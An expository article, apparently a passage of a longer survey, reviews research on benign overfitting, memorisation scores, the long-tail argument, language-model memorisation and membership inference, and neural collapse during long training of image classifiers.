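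The proof is geometric. If n points fill a fixed region, each has roughly 1/n of the volume to itself. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label can't return to the right value immediately, so it is wrong over a fair share of that point's volume. A constant share of the n points have wrong labels, and each spoils about 1/n of the region, so the spoiled total doesn't shrink. (The nearest-neighbour rule fails for the same reason.)

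The main difference from the benign linear results is the dimension. When d grows faster than n, training examples stay nearly perpendicular, so a model can fit the noise in each one along directions the others barely share. In a fixed dimension, new examples fall close to existing ones. The smoothness condition also matters because it rules out narrow spikes. The distance-weighted average described earlier is benign even in a fixed dimension because it has a spike at every wrong label. Karhadkar and colleagues also cite a result by Kornowski and colleagues that the same type of two-layer network overfits benignly when d exceeds about n² log n, but is only tempered in one dimension.

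Image classification looks closer to the fixed-dimension case. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, and taking more photographs would not add pixels. The network experiments with flipped labels also showed tempered overfitting. But tempered overfitting can be mild. For regression with a Laplace kernel, a common method, Mallinar and colleagues found that the excess error is proportional to 1/d, where d is the dimension, so it may be small even when d is only moderately high. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) say that overfitting in practice often falls between benign and harmful, and much closer to benign.

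### Good test error that requires bad training error

Interpolation can lead to high test error even when no label is wrong. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) constructed a regression problem where, within a natural class of predictors, any predictor with low test error must fit the training data badly. They call this benign misfitting.

Each input has one informative coordinate, the spike, with variance γ, and d nuisance coordinates with variance 1. The correct label is the spike coordinate divided by √γ. Every training example has a spike value of √γ, so its label is 1, and the nuisance parts of the training examples are exactly perpendicular to one another. The class consists of linear predictors whose weight vectors are weighted sums of the training inputs. Gradient descent on a linear model reaches such a predictor if it starts from zero. Always predicting zero gives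 training and test errors of 1.

A predictor needs the right weight on the spike to do well on new inputs. The interpolator's weight vector is a linear combination of the training inputs, so it also contains their nuisance parts. These contribute little to the prediction on a new input but a lot on a training input, because the vector includes that input's own nuisance part. With the right spike weight, predictions on training inputs would therefore overshoot their labels. The interpolator fits the labels by making all its weights smaller, which leaves too little weight on the spike. With γ = 100, d = 50,000 and 500 examples, it has half the right spike weight, and its test error is about (1 − ½)² = 0.25.

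Here are the values from Ranade and Sahai's formulas. The last column adds a calculation of how often the same model's prediction and the correct answer have opposite signs on new inputs.

| Predictor | Examples | Prediction where the label is 1 | Training error | Test error | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolator | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 17% |
| Best in class | 15 | 25.75 | 613 | 0.25 | 17% |
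| Interpolator | 500 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 3% |
| Best in class | 500 | 1.98 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 3% |

With only about 15 examples, the best predictor in the class matches the test error that the interpolator reaches with 500. It does so by predicting nearly 26 on training inputs whose label is 1. A single epoch of training can produce such a predictor. In a calculated run with 100 examples and a large step size, test error fell to about 0.07 during the first epoch while training error rose to about 24. Further epochs at that step size raised the test error.

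For a classifier, the last column matters most. In this model the best predictor is the interpolator multiplied by a positive number, so for a given training set their outputs always have the same sign. The interpolator with 500 examples gets far more signs right than the best predictor with 15, although their squared errors are equal. Misfitting helps here only by changing the scale of the outputs. The training inputs are highly artificial, though Ranade and Sahai report that the effect persists when training and test inputs come from the same distribution.

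### Does benign interpolation contradict learning theory?

The central results of statistical learning theory, the classical mathematics of generalization, bound the gap between training error and true error for every classifier in a class at once, a property called uniform convergence. A class has this property only if its capacity, roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels, is limited. This is why textbooks warn that a perfect fit to noisy data is a sign of overfitting.

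*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews the dispute over whether interpolating networks undermine the theory. Critics point out that large networks can fit even random labels, so their capacity is too great for the usual bounds to be informative. Noisy labels are a further problem, because an interpolating classifier has zero training error, and the gap between its training and test error therefore equals its test error. If the best possible classifier has error q, no valid bound on the gap can go below q, however many examples there are. With 10% of labels flipped, the bound can't go below 10 percentage points, even for a classifier that matches the best possible one.

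Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, in *Deep learning* (2021), wrote that benign overfitting "appears to contradict accepted statistical wisdom" and suggested that it involves a new principle. Another classical explanation, that a predictor generalizes because replacing one training example barely changes it, also fails. According to *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026), replacing one example can noticeably change an interpolating predictor, but mostly in directions that hardly affect its average error.

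Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that deep learning does not require rethinking generalization. Simple linear models reproduce both benign overfitting and double descent (a second fall in test error as models grow). In Wilson's account, a flexible model needs only a mild preference for simple solutions among those that fit the data to show both effects.

Others have adapted the old tools. Koehler and colleagues, in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021), derived guarantees for minimum-norm interpolators from effective-rank conditions like Bartlett's. Bartlett's own lecture slides, on the site of the Isaac Newton Institute, split a benign predictor into a simple part that does the predicting and a spiky part that fits the noise, and apply classical theory to the simple part. (In a similar spirit, *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*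 (2026) distinguishes the label noise a classifier has to store from what it expresses in its predictions.)

Sterkenburg and colleagues see no contradiction between the classical theorems and networks that fit every training label yet generalize well. The theorems state when good generalization is guaranteed, and a method without the guarantee may still generalize well on particular data. But they don't accept simplicity as a full explanation. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas the newer accounts concern the simplicity of the one model that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. A single model's simplicity also depends on how the model is described. The curves sin(αx) have one adjustable number, yet as a class they have infinite capacity. Some newer bounds are informative for individual networks,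 but only when a network that fits the data is compressible, which is itself an assumption about the data.

The theorems on interpolation support this objection. The functions in Karhadkar and colleagues' theorem are almost the smoothest that fit the labels, yet their excess error persists. In linear regression, the same minimum-norm rule can succeed or fail depending on how the inputs' variance is spread across directions. A preference for simple solutions can therefore explain good predictions only together with facts about the data.

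## Experiments that measure memorisation

A theorem can show that fitting wrong labels need not ruin a classifier, but it can't show how much of a real network's training accuracy comes from memorisation. Researchers have measured this mainly by scrambling the labels to see what a network can fit when there is no pattern to learn, and by leaving individual examples out of the training set to see which predictions change.

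### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a label drawn at random from the ten classes. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane" throughout training. They then trained standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels. Because the random labels are unrelated to the images, a network can get a training example right only by memorising it or by guessing, which succeeds one time in ten.

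The networks were reduced versions of two convolutional designs, Inception and AlexNet, and plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. Each cell in this table gives training accuracy, then test accuracy, in percent. Regularisation means a penalty on large weights and, for Inception and AlexNet, random cropping of the images.

| Network | True labels, regularised | True labels, not regularised | Random labels, not regularised |
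|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100 / 89.05 | 100 / 85.75 | 100 / 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 99.90 / 81.22 | 100 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 100 / 53.35 | 100 / 52.39 | 100 / 10.48 |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 99.80 / 50.39 | 100 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |

Every network fitted more than 99% of the random labels and did no better than chance on the test set. For Inception without regularisation, the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the architecture, training method and training accuracy were the same. Networks could also fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels on about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes.

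The experiment ruled out a family of explanations for why networks do well on new data. If a theorem bounds the gap between training and test accuracy using only the network's design and training method, the bound is the same for true and random labels. It must allow the 90-point gap found with random labels, so it cannot explain the 14-point gap found with true ones. Zhang and colleagues applied this reasoning to two standard measures of capacity, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, and to uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change any prediction. A later republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, turns the experiment into a general test, under which a proposed measure of generalization cannot be good if it is the same for true and random labels. Bounds that depend on the data or the trained weights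 can still pass this test.

Regularisation didn't explain the good results either. Removing it lowered test accuracy by 3.3 points for Inception and 5.2 for AlexNet, while replacing Inception with the three-layer plain network lowered it by 33. Removing regularisation had a larger effect on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularisation also didn't reliably prevent memorisation. The ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels with two forms of it switched on, although AlexNet with a weight penalty failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

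### Patterns first, then noise

A network that can memorise everything doesn't necessarily do so when there are patterns to learn. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starts and counted how often it got each example wrong. With real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When noise replaced the images, error rates differed between examples no more than chance would explain. If the network were learning by rote, all examples should be about equally hard, so the easy examples in real data suggest that it was using patterns they share.

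Arpit and colleagues also gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training set. Validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as the network fitted the noise. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains why the network fits the noise later. Examples that share a pattern move the weights in the same direction, while the contributions of wrongly labelled examples tend to cancel out, so early updates mostly reflect the pattern.

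### Twenty networks trained on the same random labels

The nearest-neighbour rule also memorises labels, but given the same training images and similarity measure, it always labels a new image the same way. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested whether networks that memorise the same labels also agree on new images.

Attri and Guth trained 20 convolutional networks in each of three conditions: CIFAR-10 with its true labels, CIFAR-10 with random labels, and images of random pixels. Within a condition, the networks differed only in their starting weights, so all 20 networks in the random-label condition were trained on the same random labels. After every epoch, Attri and Guth compared the probabilities the networks gave the ten classes. Their measure of disagreement is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities and highest when each network is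 certain of its answer but the answers are spread evenly over the classes.

With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they grew more confident while disagreeing more and more. Across different starting weights, the label predicted for a given test image was uniformly distributed over the classes. So the networks can't all have been copying the label of the nearest training image by some shared measure of similarity, though each might have had a measure of its own. With random pixels, they disagreed about as much as if each had picked its answers independently. (Disagreement between networks can also help to estimate test error when there are no test labels.)

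Attri and Guth then trained single networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 images and recorded the number of epochs until training accuracy reached 95%. With batch size and step size held fixed, the results followed

epochs = a + b/n

where n is the number of training images. The value of b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions, but a differed. With b set to 75,000, the formula gives:

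| Condition | a | Epochs for 3,125 images | Epochs for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

On the full dataset, memorising random labels takes about three times as many epochs as learning true ones. This agrees with the 2016 finding that random labels lengthen training by only a small constant factor.

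The fall in epochs as the dataset grows is more surprising. If a network stored each random label separately, the number of times it had to see an image shouldn't depend on how many other images there were. Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of image presentations, an + b. This can be read as a fixed 75,000 or so presentations to get started, or roughly 700 updates at 108 images each, plus a constant number per image. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the number of epochs for random labels also fell when larger datasets had larger batches and steps, which kept the number of updates per epoch constant. Attri and Guth don't identify the mechanism.

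The formula rests on one run for each setting and is meant only to describe those results. Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend. In their experiments, networks needed more epochs to fit the training data perfectly when there was more of it, especially when noise replaced some of the images. They used a different kind of network and trained to 100% training accuracy instead of 95%, so the direction of the effect may depend on these choices.

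### A memorisation score for each example

With random labels, nearly all of the training accuracy is memorisation. With true labels, a network might have predicted many of its training labels correctly without ever seeing them. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, separated the two cases with a score that Feldman (2019) had proposed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. For training example i, the score is

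mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

An example's memorisation score is the probability that a network classifies it correctly when it is in the training set, minus the probability when it isn't. Both probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. If networks classify a photograph of a bee correctly 100% of the time when it is in the training set and 30% of the time when it isn't, its score is 0.7. A typical photograph that networks classify correctly either way scores about zero.

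The average score over the training set has a simple meaning. The first term averages to the training accuracy. The second averages to the leave-one-out accuracy, which is how often networks correctly label a training example when training has left out that one example. Therefore

average score = training accuracy − leave-one-out accuracy

To a network trained without it, a left-out example is simply a new example. Leave-one-out accuracy therefore estimates accuracy on new data, for a training set that is one example smaller. With 50,000 examples, the missing one hardly matters, so the average score is close to the train-test gap. At interpolation, training accuracy is one, and the average score equals the leave-one-out error, which is close to the test error. Feldman proves the exact version, which holds on average over possible training sets. (His lemma as printed has the two errors in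 reverse order, apparently by a slip.)

A network with 100% training accuracy and 91% test accuracy has an average memorisation score of about 0.09. For the unregularised Inception network, the average is about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. With random labels, every example has about the same score, because a network trained without that example predicts its label correctly one time in ten.

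With true labels, the average doesn't determine the individual scores. A gap of 9 points could mean that 9% of the examples score 1 and the rest score 0, or that every example scores 0.09. *SoK* (2023), a review of the field, criticises earlier work for defining memorisation as the gap, partly because an average can't identify the memorised examples. Someone worried about one patient's record, or looking for mislabelled images, needs the individual scores.

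A low memorisation score doesn't prove that the network learned a general pattern. If a training set contains the same odd photograph twice, removing one copy changes little because the other is still there, so both copies score near zero.

### Which examples networks memorise

Measuring the scores directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs, because each example would have to be left out in turn and enough networks trained each time to get the random error below 0.1. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Each example was in the training data for about 70% of the networks and left out for the other 30%, so Feldman and Zhang could score every example with the same set of networks. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images in each of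 100 classes.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 scored above 0.25. Memorisation played a much smaller part on MNIST, where the images vary less and each class has more examples. Images with scores near zero were typical of their class, while those near one were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Scores from different network designs were similar, especially when the designs had similar accuracy.

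These scores probably overstate memorisation on the full datasets somewhat. The CIFAR-100 networks trained on 70% of the data had a test accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 75.9% for a network trained on all of it. By the identity above, lower accuracy means a higher average score if the networks fit their training labels equally well.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut in which they trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. Only 38 examples then had memorisation scores above 0.25. The earlier layers had already been trained on every example, so leaving one out when retraining the last layer made almost no difference. Most of the memorisation must therefore happen before the last layer.

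### The long-tail argument

The results on benign overfitting describe when memorising labels does little harm. Feldman goes further and argues that on many natural datasets, a classifier has to memorise labels, including some that turn out to be useless, to come close to the best achievable accuracy.

The argument starts from the variety within each class. Photographs of birds include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. Each combination of species and setting is a subpopulation. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, which is called a long-tailed distribution. A training set will therefore contain only one example from many of the subpopulations.

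If the label of one of these single examples isn't predictable from the rest of the data, the classifier can get it right only by memorising it. Whether this helps depends on how common the example's subpopulation is. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the population, memorising the example should improve predictions on others of its kind and lower the test error by an amount on the order of 1/n. If it is far rarer, memorising the example gains almost nothing. A single example isn't enough to tell which case applies, so the best policy is to memorise them all.

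Feldman turns this into an inequality for correctly labelled data:

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (expected number of single examples not fitted)

Here τ is the expected share of the population that belongs to a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/n. Ignoring all of these examples would raise the error by about 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points. With ten classes, a guess is right a tenth of the time, which reduces the increase to the 7 points that Feldman reports. This is a large increase, since the best achievable error in this example is about 15%.

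The argument holds only if the label of one example affects predictions on the rest of its subpopulation. Otherwise one could change a classifier's answers on the training inputs alone without changing its test error, because those inputs almost never recur. Nearest-neighbour rules have this property when subpopulations form tight clusters. Feldman proves it for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions and considers it likely for neural networks.

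The same account applies to wrong labels. If a mislabelled image belongs to a common subpopulation, the model can learn the right label from the other examples, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can be harmful. If the image is the only one of its kind, its given label is still the best available guess as long as most labels are correct. A training method that does well on rare examples will therefore also memorise some errors.

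### Removing the memorised examples

If Feldman is right, removing memorised examples from the training set should lower test accuracy. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of training examples with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. So the memorised examples contributed more to test accuracy than average, even though they included outliers and mislabelled images. However, the difference is less than a point, and removing almost a third of the data reduced accuracy surprisingly little in either case.

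A more specific prediction is that a memorised example should help mainly with the few test examples that resemble it. Feldman and Zhang measured the influence of a training example on a test example as how much including the training example in the training set changes the model's chance of classifying the test example correctly. They then looked for pairs of training and test examples from the same class in which the training example's memorisation score was at least 0.25 and its influence on the test example was at least 0.15.

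| Dataset | Pairs | Test examples in pairs | Share of test set | Test examples with only one such influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test examples depended on a single training example, as the theory predicts for rare subpopulations. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang removed all the training examples in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained 100 times. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, so the memorised examples had hardly helped with other test images.

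Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session, and CIFAR-100 has many of these. Memorising a training image helps when nearly the same image is in the test set, but that is weak evidence about performance on new photographs. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and the images in those pairs usually looked alike without coming from the same set of photographs, which supports the theory. The benefit for new data is still probably smaller than 2.54 points.

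### Is memorisation necessary?

Arpit and colleagues had reported results that seem to contradict the long-tail argument. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of regularisation, including dropout, which switches off random units during training. Some of these, especially dropout, made networks much worse at fitting random labels without lowering validation accuracy on the real data. If networks can lose their ability to memorise without becoming less accurate, memorisation would seem unnecessary.

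Feldman replies that the regularised networks were still memorising the real data. Almost all of them reached nearly perfect training accuracy on the true labels, but their test accuracy was at most 78%. With a gap of over 20 points, the average memorisation score must have been above 0.2. Only two of the techniques kept training accuracy noticeably lower, at around 97%, and with those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy. The reply seems to me to show that the experiment didn't remove memorisation, but not that removing it would have done harm.

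Privacy research offers more direct evidence. Differentially private training strictly limits how much any one example can change the result, so a network trained this way cannot memorise individual labels well. Feldman cites networks that reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, when trained with differential privacy, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% without it. The loss in accuracy tends to be larger for groups that are rare in the data, as the long-tail argument predicts. But private training also adds noise to the updates, which could itself lower accuracy.

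Later theoretical work has supported the argument and shown its limits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes an information-theoretic proof that accurate learning requires memorising one-of-a-kind examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the benefit of memorisation to new combinations of rare features that a network has memorised separately.

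*Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) points out that Feldman's theorem gives only a lower bound on the error. The theorem shows what a classifier loses by not fitting rare examples, but doesn't guarantee that fitting them will make it do well. The paper also notes that memorising rare noisy examples is unnecessary when each class consists of a single noisy subpopulation. The two-cluster data in Kondo's theorem on benign overfitting are of this kind. Whether memorisation is necessary therefore depends on how varied the classes are and how many examples each variety has.

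### How memorisation grows over the epochs

The average memorisation score is close to the train-test gap, so after interpolation, further training can raise it only by raising test error. In the 4,000-epoch CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues, the gap was 8.4 points at epoch 50, 9.0 at epoch 400 and 8.9 at epoch 4000, so the last 3,600 epochs did not increase average label memorisation.

Language models usually stay far from interpolation, so their memorisation can still increase. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) adapted the memorisation score to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They replaced the chance of a correct label with the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a document that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. For each of three collections of about two million documents, they trained 400 models with about 112 million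 weights, each on a random quarter of the documents.

The models trained for 60 epochs. Validation accuracy began to fall at around epoch 5, but memorisation increased throughout training. In a collection of news articles, the memorisation scores of about 59% of the documents rose consistently across the epochs examined, and no document's score fell meaningfully. But 85% of the documents never scored above 0.2. This is consistent with the final accuracies of 47.6% on the training documents and 31.1% on the validation documents, which imply an average score of about 0.165. Unusual texts, such as articles in capital letters, tables and passages in several languages, had the highest scores. Documents with many near-copies had low scores because removing one copy left the others.

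Memorisation also starts well before validation results get worse. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added a sentence containing a random nine-digit number to a collection of financial news and trained a small language model on the combined text. They then ranked all billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigned them. Their measure, exposure, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the number of possibilities and the inserted number's rank, so it is about 30 when the inserted number ranks first.

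After one epoch on a tenth of the text, exposure was already 3, so the inserted number ranked in the top eighth. After three epochs it was 8, or the top 1 in 256. In a run on a twentieth of the text, test loss was lowest at epoch 10 and then rose. Exposure climbed quickly until epoch 10, by which time the number ranked first, and then stopped rising. Stopping training at the lowest test loss would therefore have kept the model when its memorisation of the number was strongest.

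Dropout and a penalty on large weights didn't prevent the model from memorising the random number. Training with differential privacy did, but it raised the test loss somewhat. The number was useless for predicting other text, so the long-tail argument justifies memorising it only on the grounds that the model couldn't distinguish it from useful data. These experiments used language models, and a secret number differs from a class label, but the findings agree with the observation in *SoK* that memorisation usually comes before overfitting, meaning worsening results on new data.

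### Guessing who was in the training set

The train-test gap also measures how much a network's answers reveal about its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a trained model tries to work out whether a particular example was in its training set. If the model was trained on the records of patients with a certain disease, a correct guess could expose a person's diagnosis.

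*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) describes membership inference as a game. A coin flip decides whether an example comes from the training set or is a new one from the same population. The attacker sees the example, its label and the model's output, and guesses "member" or "not a member". The attacker's advantage is the rate of "member" guesses on training examples minus the rate on new ones. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

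The simplest attack is to guess "member" whenever the model's prediction is correct. On training examples, this happens at a rate equal to the training accuracy. On new examples, it happens at a rate equal to the accuracy on new data, which the test accuracy estimates. Hence

advantage = training accuracy − test accuracy

A simple membership inference attack guesses that an example was in the training set if the network classifies it correctly. The attack's advantage, its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, equals the gap between training and test accuracy. For a network with 100% training accuracy and 91% test accuracy, the attack labels every training example as a member, but also 91% of new examples, so its advantage is 0.09. If members and non-members are equally likely, the attack is right with probability (1 + 0.09)/2, or 54.5%, slightly better than a coin flip.

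A large gap is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a model to leak membership. An attacker who sees the predicted probabilities can also use the loss, which may be much lower on training examples even when the predicted labels are equally accurate. Yeom and colleagues also constructed a malicious training procedure that hides exact membership information in a model's responses. Deep convolutional networks trained this way lost very little accuracy, and an attacker who knew the procedure could recover membership however well the networks generalized.

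Differential privacy puts an upper limit on an attacker's advantage. Its strength depends on ε, with smaller values giving more protection, and Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage can't exceed e^ε − 1. Since the simplest attack has an advantage equal to the gap, the expected gap can't exceed this limit either. At ε = 0.05, the limit is about 5 percentage points for any network and any number of epochs, provided that the guarantee covers all of training.

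## Long training without added label errors

The 4,000-epoch CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues gave little sign that long training raises test error, but it covered only one network on one dataset. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) followed 21 combinations of network and dataset through what they call the terminal phase, which begins when training error first reaches zero.

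Papyan and colleagues trained three types of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets and left the labels unchanged. They trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the others, without random cropping or flipping. They cut ImageNet down to 600 images per class, about half its usual size. Several of the datasets contain wrong or inconsistent labels that can prevent a perfect fit, so they counted the terminal phase as starting at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet.

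### Test accuracy at zero training error and at the last epoch

Each cell gives test accuracy in percent, first when training error reached zero and then at the last epoch.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 | 99.32 → 99.71 | 99.65 → 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.92 → 93.31 | 93.29 → 93.64 | 94.18 → 94.35 |
| SVHN | 93.82 → 94.53 | 94.64 → 95.70 | 95.87 → 95.93 |
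| CIFAR-10 | 87.85 → 88.65 | 88.72 → 89.44 | 91.14 → 91.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.03 → 63.85 | 66.19 → 66.21 | 77.19 → 76.56 |
| STL-10 | 65.15 → 68.00 | 69.99 → 70.24 | 67.79 → 70.81 |
| ImageNet | 47.26 → 50.12 | 65.41 → 64.45 | 65.04 → 62.38 |

Accuracy rose in 18 cases and fell in three, with a median gain of 0.35 points. The mean gain is 0.50 points, but most of it comes from three cases (VGG and DenseNet on STL-10, and VGG on ImageNet). The other 18 changes average about 0.1 points. Some gains are tiny, such as DenseNet's on CIFAR-10, which amounts to five images out of 10,000.

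Two of the three falls in accuracy are on ImageNet, the hardest dataset. DenseNet's accuracy there dropped from 65.04% to 62.38%, or about 27 more mistakes per 1,000 images. So even without added label errors, the terminal phase doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

The way Papyan and colleagues chose the runs also favours the last epoch. They tried 25 learning rates, or step sizes, for each network (10 on ImageNet) and kept the run with the lowest test error at the last epoch. If 25 runs were equally good and chance moved each one's final accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best would finish about 0.4 points above the average, which is roughly the size of the median gain. The real runs were not equally good, so luck probably contributed less than this. Even without luck, the learning rate that gives the best result after 350 epochs may not be the best one for stopping at zero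 training error. Another rate might have given a better result at that point than the first number in each cell.

Papyan and colleagues also divided the learning rate by ten twice during each run, a third and two thirds of the way through (half and three quarters on ImageNet). If a network reached zero training error before a cut, its later gain combines the effects of extra epochs and smaller steps, so the table can't show the effect of the extra epochs alone.

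### The geometry of neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens inside the network during these epochs. The layers before the last one turn an image into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant. As training continued, they observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

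- The features of training images from the same class move together until they nearly coincide with their average, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the average of all the classes, become equally long and point as far away from one another as possible.
- The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's answer comes to match a simple rule, which is to pick the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

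With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle around the overall average, for example at (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87), with 120 degrees between any two. If the classes are cats, dogs and birds, the features of every cat image in the training set are almost exactly at one corner of the triangle, those of every dog image at the second, and those of every bird image at the third.

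For C classes the shape is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, and the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1). No set of equal angles can be wider. If C vectors of length one all have the same angle θ between them, the squared length of their sum is

C + C(C − 1) cos θ

This can't be negative, so cos θ can't be lower than −1/(C − 1). With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees, and with 1,000 it is just over 90 degrees.

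The last two changes follow from the first two, as Papyan and colleagues proved, if the last layer is the maximum-margin separator that gradient descent approaches on separable data. The weights are then proportional to the class means, so the highest score goes to the class whose mean μ has the largest product h·μ with the image's features h (both measured from the overall average). The squared distance from the features to a class mean is

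‖h − μ‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h·μ + ‖μ‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and the last term is too because the means all have the same length. The mean with the largest product is therefore the nearest.

This collapse is surprising because a network can label every training image correctly even when its features are widely scattered, as long as they stay on the right side of each boundary. Papyan and colleagues found that the collapse continued well after the network stopped making mistakes on the training images, and they suggested that it helps explain why training past zero error improves accuracy on new images.

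### Collapse on training images and on new ones

Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse of features on training images. The central objection in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) is that accuracy on new images depends on where their features fall. If the features of every new image fell on the mean of its correct class, the network would make no avoidable mistakes. But this can't hold for training sets of every size, because a network trained on ten photographs would then have to classify all others as well as possible. A weaker kind of collapse, in which the features of every new image fall exactly on one of the class means, whether or not it is the correct one, is possible in principle.

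Hui and colleagues looked for both kinds of collapse in networks trained for 80,000 updates on five of the datasets that Papyan and colleagues had used. They divided the spread of features within a class by the spread between the class means, a ratio that is zero under full collapse. On training images the ratio usually fell close to zero, though less so for some networks on the harder datasets. On test images it stayed well above zero in every case. They also measured the weaker kind of collapse for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and it didn't occur either.

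Papyan and colleagues found that the nearest-mean rule increasingly matched the network's answers on test images. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because both give the wrong answer when a test image's features lie nearest to the wrong mean.

Hui and colleagues then trained a ResNet on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, each time to a training loss of about one millionth. With more training images, the features of test images varied less within each class, while those of training images varied more. The networks that had collapsed most on their training data therefore generalized worst. This makes training collapse a poor guide to accuracy when training sets differ in size, but it doesn't show that collapse does harm on a given training set. Hui and colleagues expect the within-class variation of training features to reach zero for every training set size if training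 continues forever.

Collapse could still do harm when someone reuses a network for another task. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, and the features of all images, including new ones, collapse onto two points. No classifier using those features can exceed 20% accuracy on the original ten classes, because the five classes in each group have identical features. Hui and colleagues tested a milder version. They trained a ResNet to tell animals from objects, saved it at several points, and retrained each saved version to recognise eight separate classes. The more the training features had collapsed, the lower the accuracy on the eight classes. The more collapsed versions were presumably also the later ones, so other effects of long training may have contributed.

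In *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) offered a reason why accuracy might improve in the terminal phase. They proved that, in a simplified model where training can place each image's features freely, the smallest margin on the training set grows without limit as the loss goes to zero. They also derived an upper bound on the error for new examples that shrinks as the margins between classes grow. A network that makes no training mistakes can therefore still lower this bound by widening its margins.

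One weakness of this argument is that a network can widen these margins by scaling up its scores, without changing any of its answers. The bound also assumes that the margins stay below a fixed limit, but under the first theorem they grow without limit. Finally, the error can rise even while its upper bound falls, and on ImageNet the error did rise.

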